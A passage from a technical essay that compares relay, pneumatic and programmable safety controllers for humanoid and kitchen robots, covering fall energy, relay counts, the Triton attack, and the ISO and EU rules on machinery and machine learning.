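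Dampers would let a limp humanoid sink slowly instead of dropping. Sinking to half its height releases about 570 joules, which hydraulic dampers or motor windings connected to resistors could turn into heat. But dampers do not control which way the robot falls. With limp ankles, a robot that starts at rest with its weight 2 centimetres off centre has about 0.75 seconds before its centre of mass passes its toes, so it might get down in time. A robot walking at 1 metre per second has 0.12 seconds, hardly longer than the relays and brakes need to act. A damped collapse is therefore plausible only if the robot was standing rather than walking.

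Self-locking gears, such as a worm gear with a shallow thread, let the motor turn the joint but not the reverse. They hold a load without a brake or power, which suits a lift or a heavy shelf. Because they hold by friction, they waste more than half of the motor's energy when driving, and vibration can make them creep. They are also the worst choice when the arm pins someone's hand, because the person cannot push the arm away unless the designer has put a clutch after the gear.

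Venting an air-powered joint does the opposite. The piston's force soon drops from 100 newtons to almost nothing, and a trapped person can move the arm aside. An arm with no counterweight then comes down under its own weight, and the 5-kilogram one would rest on the hand beneath it with about 25 newtons. That is less than half the 62 newtons the motor-driven version could exert, but it does not go away by itself. Closing the valves instead of venting would hold the arm up on trapped air, but would also keep the pressure on the hand.

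The most dependable option is to keep the robot's energy low before the fallback takes over. If the moving part of the kitchen arm behaves like a 2-kilogram mass at the hand, it carries 1 joule at 1 metre per second and 0.06 joules at 0.25 metres per second. At the lower speed, an impact may do little harm even if the fallback trips late or not at all, although the tea can still scald. Smaller humanoids fall with less energy. Mass grows with the cube of height and the drop grows with height, so the energy of a fall grows with the fourth power of height. A half-size Digit 5 would weigh 16 kilograms and fall with about 71 joules instead of 1,140, but it could not reach the shelves or lift the loads that customers want it for.

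Robots on wheels avoid most of the problem. Claims Journal notes that humanoids with legs are less predictable and a bigger risk near people than similar machines with wheels. If a robot's base extends 30 centimetres from its centre in every direction and its centre of mass is half a metre above the floor, it tips only when it brakes harder than 0.6 times gravity, or about 5.9 metres per second squared. Brakes that slow it at 5 metres per second squared would stop it upright, though with a small margin, and it would stay upright with the power off. A category 0 stop is therefore a reasonable response to most lunges by such a machine, but it would not free the pinned hand or right the tilted cup.

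If a robot needs legs and works in one place, it could be attached to an overhead rail by the kind of fall-arrest reel that roof workers use. If the cable runs out too fast, weighted pawls swing outwards and lock the drum, much as a centrifugal switch opens its contacts. The reel catches the robot regardless of what the balance controller, the policy or the relays do, but it only works while the robot is under the rail.

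## Hardwired logic compared with programmable safety controllers

Designers today usually implement a robot's speed limit or emergency stop with a programmable safety controller, such as the one Agility Robotics put inside Digit, instead of relays. The sixth premise, that hardwired logic does the job better, holds narrowly for one or two simple limits but fails once a rule depends on where the robot and the people are.

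### How a safety controller works

An ordinary PLC can fail with an output stuck on and may not detect the fault. Safety controllers guard against this with duplication and constant testing. Typically, two processors read the same inputs, run the same safety program and compare their results every cycle. If the results differ, the controller turns its outputs off. The processors also test their memory, check that the stored program has not changed, and compare their clocks.

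The controller also tests the wiring. It switches each output off for less than a millisecond, too briefly for a contactor to drop out, and measures the voltage to confirm that the output can still turn off. It sends a different pattern of pulses through each channel of the emergency-stop button, so a wire that touches the other channel or the supply carries the wrong pattern. A short across one contact doesn't change the pattern, so the controller detects it only when someone presses the button and the channels disagree.

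When two processors run the same program, a mistake in it affects both. To make mistakes less likely, manufacturers restrict the programming language. Engineers usually draw ladder diagrams or connect ready-made blocks, such as one for two-hand control, and cannot use features that make a program hard to check, such as open-ended loops. An outside body examines the hardware, built-in software and programming tools against IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Its certificate does not cover the user's own program or the choice of sensors.

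*Emergency stop circuit*, a manufacturer's example, uses a programmable safety controller to stop a robot. The controller's program turns on safety relays, whose contacts operate the main contactor in the robot's power supply. If the controller's self-tests find an error, its outputs turn off regardless of the program's commands and stay off until someone resets the controller or its input/output module. The program also reads a normally closed contact on the relays and prevents a start if a relay contact has welded. The reset and start buttons work only when someone presses and releases them, so a jammed button can't start the robot. Relays still cut the power, but a program replaces the wiring between the emergency stop button and the relay coils.

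### Why factories moved safety functions out of relays

The 1997 edition of IEC 60204-1 required a category 0 emergency stop to use only hardwired electromechanical parts, which ruled out dependence on electronic logic. The 2005 edition dropped that restriction. By then, engineers had good reasons to want alternatives to relays on large machines.

One reason was fault masking, in which a healthy switch in a long chain hides a fault in another. Suppose ten guard doors share one safety relay, with their contacts in series in each channel, and a short develops across one contact on door 1. When someone opens that door, $K_2$ drops out and stops the machine, but $K_1$ stays in and correctly blocks the restart. Looking for the cause, the operator opens and closes door 2. Its healthy contacts break both channels, $K_1$ drops out, and the reset works. The machine now runs with only one good channel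 on door 1. A controller that reads each door separately can hold the fault until someone repairs it and can show which door is responsible.

Engineers also adopted safety controllers because they are easier to change. If each of six doors has to stop a different group of robots, a relay panel needs contacts for every pairing of door and robot, and regrouping the robots means rewiring the panel. With a safety controller, the engineer edits the program and repeats the tests, though a mistaken edit is also quick to make.

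### Four kinds of logic side by side

| | Relays | Air logic | Fixed solid-state circuits | Safety controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | A few dozen on/off conditions | Similar, plus simple weighted sums | Hundreds of conditions, some arithmetic | Thousands of conditions, full arithmetic |
| Speed | 5–20 ms per relay | A few ms per element, plus the tubing | Microseconds | Typically 10–50 ms in all, more over a network |
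| Wear | Contacts and springs | Seals, membranes, dirt | Very little | Very little, apart from any output relays |
| Hidden faults | Last until a restart, test or demand | Usually last until a test or demand | Pulsed designs reveal many at once | Self-tests find most of them |
| Change | Rewire | Replace tubing | Make a new board | Edit the program and retest |
| Checking | By hand, if the circuit is small | By hand, though leaks are harder to see | On paper and with instruments | User's program by reading, the rest by certificate |
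| Remote attack | No program to alter | No program to alter | No program to alter | Possible if connected to a network |

Speed matters little in choosing between relays and a safety controller for the kitchen arm. Three relays in a row take 45 milliseconds and a small safety controller takes about as long, while the arm needs 150 milliseconds to slow down after its brakes clamp.

Hidden faults matter more, and the controller has fewer of them. Suppose it has ten dangerous faults per million hours, ten times as many as the single relay in the earlier examples, because it has far more parts. If its self-tests find 99% of them and turn the outputs off, only 0.1 per million hours stay hidden. With a yearly test, the probability of failure on demand is 0.00044, a tenth of the relay's 0.0044.

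Relays have the advantage in design faults, since an engineer can examine every state of a small circuit but has to trust the certificate for the controller's built-in software. The earlier bound on joint failures can put a size on this. With two relays and a 1% doubt about the design, it gave about 10 unprotected overspeeds per million tasks. Give the controller the same 1% doubt about the limit and its wiring, and add an invented 0.1% for a fault in the maker's software. The bound becomes

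$$0.001\,(0.01 + 0.001 + 0.00044) \approx 0.0000114,$$

or 11 per million. For a single speed limit, then, the relays come out slightly ahead, by less than the uncertainty in any of the figures.

### Counting relays for a speed-and-separation rule

Many robots that share a space with people follow a speed-and-separation rule, which makes them slow down as someone approaches. Suppose the kitchen arm may move its hand at up to 1 metre per second when someone is in the outermost of three rings around it, 0.5 in the middle ring and 0.25 in the innermost. Let relay $C_i$ stay in while ring $i$ is empty, and relay $V_i$ while the hand is slower than the limit for that ring. The motors get power only if

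$$M = \prod_{i=1}^{3} (C_i + V_i).$$

That takes six relays, or twelve in two channels. The safety relay's own $K_1$, $K_2$ and $K_3$ bring the total to 15, which is a practical size for a circuit. For $n$ rings the total is $4n + 3$.

The rule is crude, though, because it ignores where the hand is. With the tea drinker in the innermost ring, the arm must crawl even while it fetches a cup from the opposite side. A better rule would use the distance between the hand and the person. To do this with relays, the designer could divide the area into eight directions and three distances, which makes 24 cells. For each cell the hand might be in, the circuit needs a speed limit for every nearby cell that a person might be in, and nearby cells with the same limit can share one speed contact:

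$$M = \prod_{j} \Big[ N_j + \prod_{k=1}^{3} \Big(V_k + \prod_{i \in S_{jk}} C_i\Big) \Big].$$

Here $N_j$ stays energized while the hand is outside cell $j$, $C_i$ while cell $i$ is empty of people, and $V_k$ while the hand is below the $k$-th of three speed limits. $S_{jk}$ is the set of cells in which a person's presence requires limit $k$ when the hand is in cell $j$. Assume that on average half the cells are close enough to the hand to require a speed limit when occupied, and that each relay has six usable contacts. Each $C_i$ then appears 12 times and needs two relays, so the 24 cells need 48. Each of the three speed signals appears once for each cell the hand can occupy, so together they need 12 relays. The hand's position signals need another 24. One channel has 84 relays and the whole circuit has 171.

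Halving the size of the cells in both directions gives 96 cells and requires about eleven times as many relays. The checking time in the table allows ten seconds for each end of each contact in the rule. The last column assumes that each relay drops out by mistake once in a million hours and that every such fault stops the arm.

| Rule | Relays | Contacts in the rule | Time to check the wiring | One false trip every |
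|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rings | 15 | 12 | 4 minutes | 7.6 years |
| 24 cells | 171 | 768 | 4.3 hours | 8 months |
| 96 cells | 1,827 | 9,984 | 55 hours | 23 days |

Railways built and maintained relay installations on the scale of the last row, but housed them in dedicated buildings. On a robot, the practical limit lies somewhere between the first and second rows. The count also leaves out the timers and extra contacts needed to compare the two channels without tripping whenever one relay is a few milliseconds slower than the other.

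A programmable safety controller can calculate the distance between the hand and the person from their positions and compare it with the separation required at the hand's current speed, so it does not need the cells. This takes a few lines of code, and a second person in the room only requires repeating them.

Whether the protection can be free of software depends on the sensors. Laying 96 pressure mats in a kitchen would be impractical. A laser scanner can measure where people are, but it has its own processors and stored program, so the protection would depend on software even if the scanner were connected to relays.

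### The attack on safety controllers in 2017

In 2017 attackers installed malware, later named Triton, on the programmable safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers shut the process down when a consistency check between their redundant processors failed, which led to the discovery of the intrusion. The attack injured nobody, but it showed that attackers could reach the equipment meant to protect the plant when other safeguards fail.

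Duplicate processors protect against random faults, but comparing their outputs would not reveal an altered program if both were running it. A circuit with no stored program cannot be reprogrammed remotely, because changing what it does means moving a wire, a contact or a tube. The Office for Nuclear Regulation gave weight to this argument in assessing the Rolls-Royce reactor. It called the choice of a hardwired protection system "an exemplar" of secure design, and judged that it considerably reduced the risk of a cyber attack causing an unacceptable release of radiation.

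The argument is even stronger for robots sold in large numbers. If a manufacturer sends updates to 10,000 arms over the internet, one intrusion could reach all of them. Rewiring the relays would require physical access to each arm, so an attacker who controlled only the learned policy could not remove the limits that the relays enforce.

Someone on site can alter hardwired logic by bridging a contact, which takes a minute, needs no password and leaves no record. Many safety controllers require a password and log every program change, so they may be better protected against a careless or hostile employee. A designer can also get much of the benefit of relays by keeping the safety controller off the network and fitting a key switch that blocks changes to its program, but the owner then loses remote diagnosis and updates.

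### What the robot standards demand

ISO 13849, the standard most machine builders use for safety functions, applies to electrical, pneumatic, hydraulic and mechanical parts. It sets five performance levels, from a to e, according to the average rate of dangerous failures. Level d covers rates from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million per hour, and level e covers rates ten times lower. The single relay in the earlier examples, at one dangerous fault per million hours, just misses level d. Two relays with a 5% common-cause share and a yearly test fail dangerously about 6 times per 100 million hours, which falls in level e. By rate alone, the emergency stop on Doosan's arms belongs in level e and the protective stop in level d.

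Besides the rate, ISO 13849 has requirements for the structure of the circuit and for fault detection, and anyone who uses software must follow a disciplined process of specification, review and testing. The standard favours simple parts in one place, its Category 1 design, which has a single channel and relies on "well-tried" components. Complex electronics such as a PLC do not count as well-tried. Designs with two channels do not have this restriction.

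ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, builds on these levels. The 2011 edition required by default level d and a structure in which no single fault disables the safety function. The 2025 edition is more explicit about what each safety function must achieve. According to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 Humanoid Safety Standards*, the second part of the new edition also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, the earlier document on robots that work alongside people, including its limits on force and pressure. Relays and certified controllers can both meet these kinds of requirements, and neither standard requires hardwired logic for a robot.

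### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law takes the same approach. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 (EU-OSHA, *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*). Annex III requires that neither hardware faults nor logic errors in a control system lead to a hazardous situation, and it does not name a technology for achieving this. Annex I lists "logic units to ensure safety functions" among the products that need special assessment, a description that fits both safety relays and programmable safety controllers.

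The rules are stricter for machine learning. Part A of the same annex lists safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machinery with such systems built in. Products in Part A must go to an outside assessor, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Ordinary logic units are in Part B, and their manufacturers can generally do the assessment themselves if they follow suitable harmonised standards.

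It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers most robot policies, because their parameters stop changing before sale. Intertek (2025), a product certification company, interprets the term as including trained models even after learning has stopped, because they evolved during training. That reading would bring Intertek more work, and parts of the Regulation support a narrower one. The risk assessment rules, for example, refer to hazards that may arise over a machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests change after sale. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, a cautious manufacturer would assume that the term covers frozen models.

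Part A probably covers a learned detector that stops the arm to prevent injury, but probably not a learned policy that only carries tea while something else provides the protection. Manufacturers therefore have a legal reason to keep learned components out of the fallback layer, but they can do that with an ordinary safety program as well as with relays.

Relay circuits spare the manufacturer some record-keeping because they have no software to log. Makers of machines with safety software must be able to trace the versions installed over five years, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in that software. If the machine also has self-evolving behaviour, its software-based safety systems must record data about their decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. Like all other control systems, a relay circuit must still withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts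 from third parties".

The Regulation also requires that a machine with self-evolving behaviour not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Limit switches can enforce the movement space, but no simple switch can enforce the task. The machine must also be unable to change its own safety limits in a dangerous way while it learns, which can be achieved by setting those limits with a screw under a locked cover. Neither a moving part nor anything the machine is holding may fall, even when the power fails. This is difficult for a humanoid whose legs fold without power. If the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, the Regulation allows the manufacturer to come as close to it as possible.

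The kitchen arm might be exempt from these rules, because the Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use, which other EU laws cover. The Regulation would apply to the same arm if it served tea in a café.

### AI rules for machinery until 2028

Machines with AI safety components had been due to come directly under the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed them from those rules on 27 July. It requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself still applies from January 2027.

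Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, argue that this leaves workers' safeguards uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), however, the existing safety requirements still apply in full during those two years, and manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. A relay circuit that fails to stop a forklift also leaves no record of why, unless its designer has added counters or indicators that hold their state.

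### Unfinished standards for robots that balance

For humanoids, the technical standards lag behind the law. IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. MTA's *ISO NP 25785-1*, a proposal for a new standard, states that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving about and that ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, does not cover industrial settings.

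ISO lists the new standard, ISO 25785-1, as a draft at the committee stage, with consultation under way. The draft covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, so its scope explicitly includes the problem with de-energise to trip. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. A second part, on complete installations, will come later. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* describes a three-year timetable that began in July 2025, which suggests completion in 2028.

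In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported on a guide covering five ISO texts relevant to the safety of humanoids and legged robots. None had been published, although a new edition of ISO 13482 was at the final approval stage. A manufacturer that wants to sell a walking robot in Europe in 2027 will therefore have to base much of its safety case on the general requirements. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) reports a first international standard for walking robots, but that standard covers how well they handle stairs, slopes and obstacles.

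China has moved faster on technical requirements. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, and on a wheeled machine a simple speed switch could detect when that limit is exceeded. They also require a humanoid to recalculate its whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds, and recommend that each joint's control loop repeat at least every millisecond, which is far too fast for relays.
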